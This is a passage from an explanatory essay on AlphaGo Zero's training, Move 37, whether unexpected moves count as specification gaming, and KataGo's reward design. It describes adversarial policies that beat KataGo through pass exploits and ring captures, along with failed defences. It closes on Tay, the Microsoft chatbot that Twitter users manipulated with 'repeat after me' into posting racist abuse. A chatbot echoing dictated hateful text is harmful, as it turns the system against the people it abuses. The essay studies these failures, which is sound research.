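*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖².

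The first term penalises errors in predicting the winner. If the network predicted 0.10, this term is 0.81 after a win and 1.21 after a loss. Over many similar positions, the prediction that minimises this term is the average result.

The second term, −π · log *p*, is the sum over all moves of −π(*a*) log *p*(*a*). It is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and large when the network gives a low probability to a move the search visited often.

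The third term discourages large weights, which reduces the risk that the network will memorise its training positions. ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and *c* is a regularisation constant of 0.0001. This *c* is unrelated to the search constant in the formula for *U*, although authors often use the same letter for both.

In the example, the second term raises B's prior. Suppose the position occurs in the first 30 moves, so π is each move's share of visits, which is 0.89 for B, 0.07 for A and 0.04 for C. The network calculates a raw number for each move and converts these numbers into probabilities. Reducing the second term changes each raw number in proportion to π − *p*, which is about +0.87 for B, −0.53 for A and −0.34 for C.

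If one training step changed the raw numbers by exactly these amounts, B's probability would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07. Real steps are far smaller and alter weights that also affect every other position, so the change takes many steps. With a prior of 0.07, B's bonus in the next search would reach 0.21 after only 9 visits, whereas before it took 100 visits to reach 0.20.

The second term does not include the result of the game, so B's prior rises whether or not the player who chose B won. The result affects *v* instead. If games with B usually end in defeat, the network learns to give the positions after B lower values, later searches visit B less, and its prior falls again. No term compares the program's moves with those of human players, so an unusual move carries no penalty, and its prior can keep rising as long as searches favour it.

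### Why the search and the network improve each other

The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, because it examines what could happen next. Training then brings the network's initial move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can use its 1,600 simulations to look further into promising lines. The games also become stronger, so training on their results teaches the network to evaluate positions by how they turn out under better play.

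Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. With 5 seconds per move, search raised the fully trained network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The rating without search was slightly below that of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

An accident at Facebook suggests that learning from the search matters too. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian et al., 2019), which describes a replication of AlphaZero, reports a run in which the team mistakenly gave the second term of the loss only 1/362 of its proper weight. The network still learned to evaluate positions, but it learned very little about which moves to suggest. The program reached roughly the level of a good amateur, and further progress was extremely slow. This was one unplanned run, not a careful experiment, but the result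 is what one would expect if the search needs good priors.

Why visit counts should make good training targets was not obvious at first. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution to a well-defined problem, which is to choose the probabilities *y* that maximise

Σ *Q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ × KL(*p*, *y*).

The first part is the average value of the moves under *y*. The second part penalizes departures from the network's priors, with KL measuring how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution makes *Q* + *U* equal for all moves. In the example, they were nearly equal after 1,600 visits.

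The weight of the penalty, λ, falls as the number of visits grows. With three moves and a search constant of 1, it is about 0.097 after 100 visits and 0.025 after 1,600. A short search therefore stays close to the network's prior, while a long search can depart from it if the evaluations are good enough. This is how B could go from a prior of 2% to 89% of the visits.

None of this guarantees an improvement. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) states that a new policy is usually required to do at least as well as the old one from every position, and better from at least one. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows how a search can fail to meet this requirement. Suppose three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random with these probabilities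 earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the best it finds earns 0, because it never examines the third.

This example is simpler than AlphaGo Zero's search, but the real program can miss a move in the same way if the move's prior is low and the noise does not help. Grill and colleagues add that visit counts respond slowly when the search finds a good move late. Both problems are worst with few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues accept that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, and their alternative method produced its largest gains in short searches. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes training on visit counts as extremely successful in practice, even though it lacks a guarantee.

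There were theoretical reasons to expect AlphaGo Zero to improve, but its developers also tested whether it did. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It had to win more than 55% of them to take over producing self-play games. This is good evidence that each new network that took over was stronger than the one it replaced, at least in games between the two.

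### What the designers supplied

The designers gave the program the following:

- **The rules.** The program knows which moves are legal and what position follows from each. It also knows when a game is over, including a limit of 722 moves.
- **The scoring.** Tromp–Taylor scoring determines the winner in self-play and whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game.
- **The board's shape and symmetries.** The network's structure fits the grid, and training and search both make use of the symmetries. The network also sees each position from the point of view of the player to move, because the two colours follow the same rules apart from White's extra points.
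- **The search and training settings.** An automatic procedure chose the search settings by testing how well the program played with a network from a preliminary run. The designers chose the training settings to suit a type of network already successful in image recognition.

Silver and colleagues count the first three as knowledge of Go. The settings affect which moves the program finds, although they are not facts about the game. A lower search constant or less noise would have made the program explore less.

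The designers did not exclude any legal move. Earlier Go programs all excluded moves that filled in their own eyes, which are empty points that a player has surrounded. Eyes protect a group of stones from capture, so filling one is usually a serious mistake. AlphaGo Zero had to learn this. Allowing every legal move also meant that no rule of thumb from human play could remove a good but unlikely move before the search began.

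Some of what the designers supplied was probably unnecessary. AlphaZero did without the symmetries, the 400-game test and the separate tuning of the search for each game, and used 800 simulations per move in training. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero also trained on larger batches of positions. Danihelka and colleagues explain that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned a model of the rules from its own experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in MuZero, with search improving the network and the network improving the next search.

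## The moves human players did not expect

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go before finding anything new to them. Silver and colleagues tracked this over the three-day training run by recording when particular corner sequences appeared in self-play games, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same.

| Hours of training | What the program was doing |
|---|---|
| 3 | Capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner |
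| 10 | Playing a weak corner move more often than any other corner sequence |
| 19 | Showing a grasp of life-and-death, influence and territory |
| 36 | Outperforming AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 47 | Playing the 3-3 invasion more often than any other corner sequence |

Life-and-death is the question of whether a group of stones can survive. Influence is the effect stones have on later fighting in open parts of the board.

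A 3-3 invasion starts with a stone on the third line from both edges of a corner, usually underneath an opposing stone already there. Human professionals often play it. Later in the run, when it was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero found a new variation and came to prefer it. Silver and colleagues describe such variants as previously unknown. They do not explain how they checked this, though one of them was Fan Hui, the European champion.

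David Silver, the paper's first author, said in a 2020 interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the program found all the joseki that people played and then discarded some in favour of its own. The published evidence shows the discovery of only five joseki. Silver also gave the training time as 40 days, although the published timeline comes from the three-day run.

According to Silver, self-play keeps whatever works against the program's current version, so millions of "micro discoveries" build on each other. The new variation fits this account because it modifies a sequence the program was already playing.

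AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Human beginners learn very early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. A likely reason is that a ladder can last for dozens of moves, and a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether it works. A person can follow the zigzag with a finger, but the program has to find every step by search or learn the whole pattern.

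### Compared with a network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from the KGS Go server. At first it played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The researchers then tested both networks on games between professionals.

| Network | Chose the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
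|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was weaker at Go. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The percentages are weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero learned a different strategy. If 60% of professionals would play a natural-looking move in some position and 40% a slightly better one, a network that always picks the natural-looking move predicts professionals better but plays worse than one that always picks the other. Lower agreement may therefore only mean that AlphaGo Zero shared fewer human mistakes. It still chose the professional's move about half the time, and the stronger instance agreed with professionals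 more often than the weaker one. The unfamiliar corner sequences are better evidence because they are specific moves that professionals did not play.

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but their own table gives it the larger error, as the last column shows. If the table is right, AlphaGo Zero predicted the results of human games more accurately than a network trained on them. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the engineers gave the prediction of the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when training the second network, to stop it from memorising results.

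### The matches against earlier versions

AlphaGo Zero played two matches of 100 games, under the same time limits and rules as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
|---|---|---|
| Result for AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 | 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Zero's training | 3 days | 40 days, with a larger network |
| Opponent's hardware | 48 TPUs across many machines | 4 TPUs in one machine |
| Time per player | 2 hours, then three 60-second periods | The same |

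AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks, so it did not beat AlphaGo Lee by having more hardware during the games.

The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative about the value of human data, because the two programs shared a learning algorithm, a search algorithm and a network design. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Master started by learning from human games, used hand-designed features of the position, and played positions out with quick, rough moves as part of its search. AlphaGo Zero's win shows that a program could be stronger without learning from human games, but any of these differences could have contributed to the result, so the match does not show that human games held AlphaGo Master back.

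In a separate tournament with 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, 327 points above AlphaGo Master. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 87% of games, close to the 89% it won in the slower match. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest rating achieved by a human player at no more than 3,900.

### Move 37

AlphaGo Lee played the most famous unexpected move in computer Go in March 2016, about a year and a half before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. In the second game of the match in Seoul, the two players had played most of their early moves in the corners. AlphaGo then placed its 19th stone, the 37th move of the game, in a largely empty area on the right-hand side.

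The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre. Silver said in the interview that players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but this one was on the fifth. Players usually object that playing so high lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. He recalled that the move shocked Go players, and some wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

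Marc Lanctot, who had helped build AlphaGo, was watching the game at DeepMind's London office. He told Dharna and colleagues that his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the software well, was narrating it for the others. The move surprised Baker, who paused and then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan could be, unsure how the game would unfold. Lanctot said he did not grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public's reaction.

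*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports that Lee left the room, then came back and studied the board for 15 minutes before replying. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match 4–1.

#### What AlphaGo had learned from people

Grupen makes the common mistake of confusing AlphaGo Lee with AlphaGo Zero, writing that AlphaGo learned from scratch with no human input beyond the algorithm and the rules. AlphaGo Lee's policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, and reinforcement learning then refined it. A second network learned to evaluate positions from the results of self-play games.

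Move 37 shows, if anything, that a program can learn from human games and still depart from them, so it is not evidence of what a program can find without human data. Most likely, the search chose the move because evaluations learned from self-play outweighed what the program had learned about human preferences.

#### How unlikely the move was

After the match, a Google blog post put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui gives the same figure in a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture, and attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations. *Leveling the Playing Field* gives a probability close to one in ten million, citing an article in Wired. The 1 in 10,000 figure is more reliable because it comes from DeepMind, which produced the estimate. The one in ten million figure is probably a copying error.

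The estimate is a model's prediction, not a count of what people did in that position. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked this one about once in 325 attempts. The model's figure is about 30 times lower, so it predicted that people would tend to avoid the move. But the model would presumably have given very low probabilities to many terrible moves too, so the estimate measures how unusual Move 37 was, not how good it was.

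Google's post gives the same estimate of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won. A human played that move, so the figure describes what a typical player would do, not what a great player can do under pressure.

### How human play changed

Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong" about Go. He was exaggerating, since AlphaGo Zero's network often agreed with professionals, but players did change how they played.

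Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each move, comparing the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's choice. This involved 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

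Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, which nobody in the data had played before, and these became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have led players to break with tradition and explore, which may have improved their play.

The improvement could also come from imitation. If a player memorises a program's opening and is the first person to use it in a professional game, the move counts as novel although the player did not invent it. It will also score well, because a similar program scores it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of human games from the last 300 years, in which a program like AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as people more and more often. The agreement rose steeply after such a program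 became publicly available in 2017, as one would expect if players were copying it. Copying a much stronger player is still a good way to improve, so this objection weakens the claim about exploration more than the claim about better play.

*Computers and chess masters* reviews two studies that give better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of decisions had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

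In the second study, Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to such a program with Go players in the Korean Army, who did not. Only those with access improved significantly. Army life may have held players back in other ways, but a general trend towards better play should have helped both groups. AlphaGo Zero cannot be the only cause, since the improvement Choi and colleagues measured began before DeepMind presented it.

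### Whether the moves were specification gaming

The unexpected moves were arguably not specification gaming, because DeepMind wanted its programs to win at Go, the reward measured exactly that, and the moves won games.

DeepMind wanted to win. Before any of the moves were played, it had arranged a public match against one of the world's best players, under agreed rules and with a $1 million prize. According to Google's post, the company also wanted general methods that it could apply to other problems. But this wider aim depended on strong play and did not rule out strange moves.

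Designers can also have goals they don't think to write down, like the physicists who wanted to protect the coils of their tokamak. Go leaves little room for such goals because the program could only place a stone on a legal point, pass or resign. It had no way to win by damaging something outside the game.

AlphaGo Zero's reward depended only on who won, which is as close to the intended goal as a reward is likely to get. The small gaps between the two came from how training decided who had won. Training used Tromp–Taylor scoring while the matches used Chinese rules, and some self-play games ended when the program resigned based on its own evaluation. Exploiting either gap would not have helped the program in the matches, where it had to beat a different program under Chinese rules. Its 100–0 and 89–11 results are strong evidence that high reward in training went with real wins, at least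 against those two opponents.

The claim that these moves won games is the weakest part of the argument, because players win with a whole series of moves. Silver credits Move 37 with creating a pattern in the centre that eventually won the game. He may well be right, but AlphaGo also won three other games in the match, and might have won this one with an ordinary move. A fair test would be to play the position out many times with Move 37 and many times with the best alternative, and compare the results. Shin and colleagues do something similar for human moves. The same problem applies to the new joseki, because AlphaGo Zero's match results reflect everything it had learned, not just its corner play.

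The argument does not depend on this premise. A proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense only if raising it sometimes lowers the true reward, which cannot happen when winning is both the proxy and the true reward. If Move 37 had been a blunder that lost the game, it would have been an ordinary mistake, not specification gaming. The premise matters only for the claim that the move was a good discovery.

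Whether the move was creative doesn't matter here either, because an exploit can also be creative. *Leveling the Playing Field* reports that Pedro Domingos thought the move was creative, while another expert, Jerry Kaplan, credited clever programming.

#### Could experts have recognised a good move?

The accounts suggest that most experts could not see that Move 37 was good before AlphaGo won, so their judgement provides little independent evidence for it. Many viewers took it for a mistake, and Baker, who understood both the game and the program, could not immediately explain it. Lee thought about the move for 15 minutes, which shows that he took it seriously, but a player might do the same after a baffling error.

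It is harder to tell when people formed their favourable judgements. Grupen reports that Fan Hui called the move "beautiful" afterwards, when people may already have known who won. Silver gave his interview four years after the match, and Lanctot wrote his account even later. People who know that a strange move came before a victory tend to find reasons for it.

Experience may have made the move harder to judge. Noam Brown, who led the development of the poker program Libratus, said top players had long ignored very large bets because they associated them with bad players. Libratus showed that such bets worked well with the right hands at the right moments. A rule against fifth-line shoulder hits could similarly exclude many bad moves and a few excellent ones.

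*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats Move 37 as an example of knowledge that only machines have, which was more accurate on the day of the game than in the years since. Silver said in 2020 that players had come to consider the move reasonable and that it had become part of Go knowledge. Players could learn to recognise it later, with time to study the position and strong programs to test their ideas against.

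The rules of Go determine who has won, so DeepMind did not need experts to approve Move 37. If it had instead rewarded each move by how good professionals thought it looked, Move 37 would probably have scored low, and training would have made such moves less likely.

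## What the win-or-lose reward and self-play leave out

A program can win at Go and still play in ways that puzzle or annoy people, because a reward of +1 or −1 depends only on who won. It can also lose to a weak player even with a correct reward if it never learned to handle the positions that player creates.

### Why the margin does not matter

A win by half a point and a win by 50 points both earn +1. The value of a move is therefore

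*V* = P(win) − P(loss) = 2 × P(win) − 1,

and the margin does not appear in it. Suppose move A wins by half a point with probability 0.99, while move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. Every loss is by half a point.

| Move | Win-or-lose value | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.49 |
| B | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 18.975 |

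If move A is more likely to win but move B has the larger expected margin, a program that maximises its chance of winning plays A, and one that maximises its expected margin plays B. Under the win-or-lose reward, B would still be the worse move even if it won by 200 points, because the reward does not depend on the margin.

The program gives up points when this makes the win slightly more certain, but otherwise the margin does not affect its choice of move. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their prior probabilities. When a win is certain, the program therefore chooses moves mostly according to these probabilities. Training then adjusts the probabilities to match the visits, so nothing shifts them towards moves that keep more points.

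### Slack moves in the 2016 match

The program that beat Lee Sedol also played to win, whatever the margin. Commentators thought move 167 of the second game looked slack, but AlphaGo won the game. In a blog post about the match, Irpan (2016) recalled that commentators on that game had pointed out seemingly bad moves that gave up points. He said he knew nothing about Go, but explained that a game-playing program maximises its chance of victory above all else.

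Fan Hui, who had played against AlphaGo nearly every day for months, saw something similar in the first game. In his view, "AlphaGo does not pursue the biggest victory, only the most certain one". Quartz reports his estimate that AlphaGo took fewer risks and played to keep a slight lead once it put its chance of winning above 70%. At move 80 he wrote "Statement of victory!" in his notebook, and found that AlphaGo had put its chance of winning at 74%.

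The reward can explain this even if the program has no switch at 70%. A player who is ahead often has several safe moves that each give up a few points, and the win-or-lose value favours the safest. A player who is behind has to take risks, because safe moves lead to a narrow but certain defeat. The program's style should therefore change gradually as its lead grows, and 70% may just be where Fan could see the change.

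The slack moves did not spoil AlphaGo's record either. All five games ended in resignation, so nobody counted a margin.

### Hopeless moves

Suppose a program is behind and must choose between a quiet move that certainly loses by 2 points and a risky invasion that wins one time in ten and otherwise loses by 40. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin, the quiet move has a value of −1 and the invasion has a value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the program invades. A person who badly needed to win would probably do the same.

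The moves start to look hopeless when no invasion has a real chance. The program keeps playing until its evaluation falls below the resignation threshold, and until then tiny differences between very low values decide its moves. For example, it may be able to threaten a group of stones in a way that any competent opponent will answer, at a cost to itself of a few points. Suppose the search spends 97% of its visits on the correct answer, which has a value of −0.99 for the program, and 3% on mistakes, which have a value of 0.50. The average for the threat is

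0.97 × (−0.99) + 0.03 × 0.50 ≈ −0.945.

If the quiet moves average −0.96, the program makes the threat. The opponent answers it, and on the next turn another pointless threat may average higher than the quiet moves for the same reason. The points lost to these threats do not count, because the reward cannot fall below −1.

These threats are usually poor traps. A person who is losing might look for complications that their particular opponent is likely to misjudge, but the search assumes that the opponent evaluates positions as the program does.

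The win-or-lose reward also gives a program no reason to resign. Resigning guarantees a reward of −1, and playing on can't earn less. DeepMind's engineers had to add a separate rule to make the program resign.

### Drummond's criticism

In an October 2016 interview with Chris Duckett for ZDNet, the computer vision researcher Tom Drummond said that AlphaGo ignored the courtesies of the game and played "insulting moves", and he called for richer feedback. Players may well feel insulted by a move that can work only if they overlook something obvious. Drummond was talking about the 2016 program, but his point applies to any program with the same reward.

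The rules of Go ignore the margin of victory and do not forbid pointless threats, so winning by more and avoiding such threats were never part of the task. This is a good answer to a charge of specification gaming, but a weaker one to Drummond, who was questioning whether DeepMind should have wanted more than wins. Anyone who offered the same program as a teacher or practice partner would have good reason to care about both the margin and the threats.

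### KataGo's reward for points

David Wu designed KataGo partly for people who want to analyse their own games, and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. For these purposes, slack moves are a real defect. He therefore made the program value points as well as wins. If the final score difference is *x* points, the program's objective on a full-sized board is

*U*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / 19).

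The first part is the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part rises with the margin but levels off, so it stays between −0.4 and 0.4. Wu centred the curve on *x*₀, the score difference that the network predicts at the start of the search, to encourage the program to pick up likely points without chasing large, improbable gains.

Any certain win still beats any certain loss, because a win is worth more than 0.6 and a loss less than −0.6. But the extra term can change the choice between uncertain moves. If *x*₀ is 0, the formula gives these values for the earlier example:

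| Move | Value of winning | Value of points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.987 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.196 | 1.096 |

KataGo's objective therefore favours B, and would do so as long as B's chance of winning stayed above about 90%. Under this objective, winning by 20 points instead of half a point outweighs up to nine more losses in every 100 games.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer wants. If the designer cares only about winning, switching from A to B raises KataGo's objective but lowers the true reward, so the objective is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If the designer cares about the expected margin instead, the win-or-lose reward is hackable, because switching from B to A raises it but lowers the margin.

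The formula also includes a weight that someone has to choose. Wu started with 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. He did not report a run that removed only this term, so it is unclear how many games the program loses because of it.

A program can get richer feedback while keeping the same objective. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone does not identify which part of the board was responsible. The errors in its ownership predictions are concentrated in that corner, so the network can correct the misjudgment from fewer games. In Wu's comparison runs of about two days, a version without these extra predictions finished 190 Elo points below the full one.

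This supports Drummond's call for richer feedback, even if the designer only wants to win. It doesn't help teach a system manners, because the rules of Go, which define the score, don't define what counts as an insult.

Because KataGo takes the score into account, it can learn even from positions where the winner is already clear. It plays its self-play games to the end instead of resigning, but searches less once one side is clearly losing. Wu thinks this adds little computation and makes the training data less biased.

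### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversaries beat KataGo almost every time, even though they lose to amateurs.

An adversary's network starts from random weights and learns from games against KataGo, using only the positions where it is the adversary's turn. When the adversary searches, it uses KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's moves. The researchers could therefore query that network on any position, although they did not use its weights. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary improved, they moved to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

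Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner, left some stones in the area KataGo controlled, and waited for KataGo to pass. Human players would normally treat those stones as dead and remove them. Tromp–Taylor scoring leaves them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the empty area around them and lost when the adversary passed too. KataGo had trained under this kind of scoring, so it should have captured the stones before passing. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

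They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. The attack also works on the original program:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough because they come from only 50 games each. More search seems to help, but 10 million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

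KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Averaging across similar positions does little to correct an error they share.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the adversary could query KataGo's network in a way an ordinary opponent could not. But people can learn its strategy without that computing power or access. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, with no help from a program. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

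### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon became almost useless, winning none of 50 games against one of the new networks at 32 simulations per move. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

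*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the neighbourhood-based design might judge small groups correctly but fail on large rings.

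| Defence | Adversary's wins at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Each row is for a different adversary trained against that defence. None of the defences stopped ring attacks, though the nine rounds made them harder. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

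Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids this. The adversary can then rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so missing information about the current position cannot explain the mistake. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search.

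More recently, *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked self-play programs in small poker games and other simple settings by removing some of their available actions. A targeted attacker did more damage than random removal, and its advantage grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Further training did not restore the programs' performance. This suggests that brittleness after self-play is not limited to Go, although the attack is of a different kind, since a Go player cannot take away an opponent's legal moves.

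### Why a correct reward is not enough

Training reduces the network's average error over the positions in its data, so common positions count for more than rare ones. For the prediction of the winner in AlphaGo Zero's design, this average is

*L* = Σ *d*(*s*) × (*z*(*s*) − *v*(*s*))²,

where *d*(*s*) is the share of the training data that consists of position *s*, *z*(*s*) is the result and *v*(*s*) is the prediction. A network that is certain of winning a lost position has *v* = 1 and *z* = −1, which gives the largest possible error, 4. If such positions made up one in 100,000 of the data, being completely wrong about all of them would add only 0.00004 to the average. An adversary steers the game towards exactly those positions, so the same mistake can decide nearly every game it plays.

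Self-play can also keep these positions rare. Both players use the same network, so if the network wrongly treats a ring of stones as safe, the ring's owner does not defend it and the opponent does not attack it. The ring survives and its owner may go on to win, so the training data seem to confirm the mistake. The reward would correct the mistake if the opponent captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In the classic version, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to what the other has done so far. A real program finds only the replies that its network and search lead it to consider. Those replies are usually enough to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, which may be why years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not exposed the ring attack.

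Random variety does not seem to be enough either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, stresses that self-play needs varied positions and says that tree search supplies some of them. KataGo's training adds more variety by trying an alternative move in 2.5% of positions and branching 5% of games into unusual openings. Wu included these partly to cover positions that result from human mistakes and would not occur in self-play. But a ring attack needs a long series of coordinated moves, which occasional random departures are very unlikely to produce.

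The evidence that rare positions cause the weakness is good but incomplete. KataGo learned to resist the original attack, without a change of reward, once a tiny share of its training games started from the right positions. But during the nine rounds of attack and defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, and new versions of the attack still worked. The network evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common, although human amateurs pick up the general idea easily. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because changing the type of network did not help, but they do not rule out a more general weakness of deep learning.

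Researchers have suggested training against a much larger collection of attacks, or replacing ordinary self-play with training against a varied population of opponents. Either change would make a network's mistakes more likely to be exposed during training, but neither has yet produced a Go program known to resist new attacks.

KataGo loses to the adversary because its network misjudges the position, not because it is gaming its specification. It gains no reward by letting the adversary capture its stones, and its estimates show that it is still playing to win. One could call the training environment a bad specification because it contained no opponents of this kind, but it was the adversary that exploited this omission, not KataGo.

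Neither team tested AlphaGo Zero. It may well have had similar weaknesses, since the ring attack also works on ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two programs built on the same general design. The adversary trained on KataGo won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero without practice against either, and human players have since used the method to beat both. Wang and colleagues also describe a separate attack that won 90% of games against a private replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

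AlphaGo Zero's match results do not show whether it was vulnerable to the ring attack. Its opponents were other versions of AlphaGo designed to play well, and the attack relies on moves that such programs would normally avoid.

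## What happened to Tay

Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its launch. Twitter users dictated much of the chatbot's worst text to it word for word, and Microsoft never explained how the program produced the rest. It is therefore unclear how far Tay learned racism from users, which is the usual explanation.

### From launch to suspension

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The chatbot wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. According to its official page, quoted in Snopes (2016), Tay was for research on "conversational understanding" and targeted 18- to 24-year-olds because they were the main users of mobile chat services in the US. A Microsoft spokeswoman told CNN (2016) that Tay was only for entertainment, but that the company would use what it learned to "inform future products".

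The most detailed timeline of the day comes from Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. He read threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoyed provoking people they considered mainstream or politically correct. The first thread about Tay started at 11:00 that morning. For several hours people tried to provoke the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user dictated. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and an example on 4chan. Thomas does not give a time zone, so his times are more reliable for the order of events than for how long after the launch they happened.

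Tay's offensive messages included racist abuse, praise for Hitler, Holocaust denial and calls for genocide. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off just past midnight with a message about needing sleep, after posting more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours, too many for a small team to check before they appeared.

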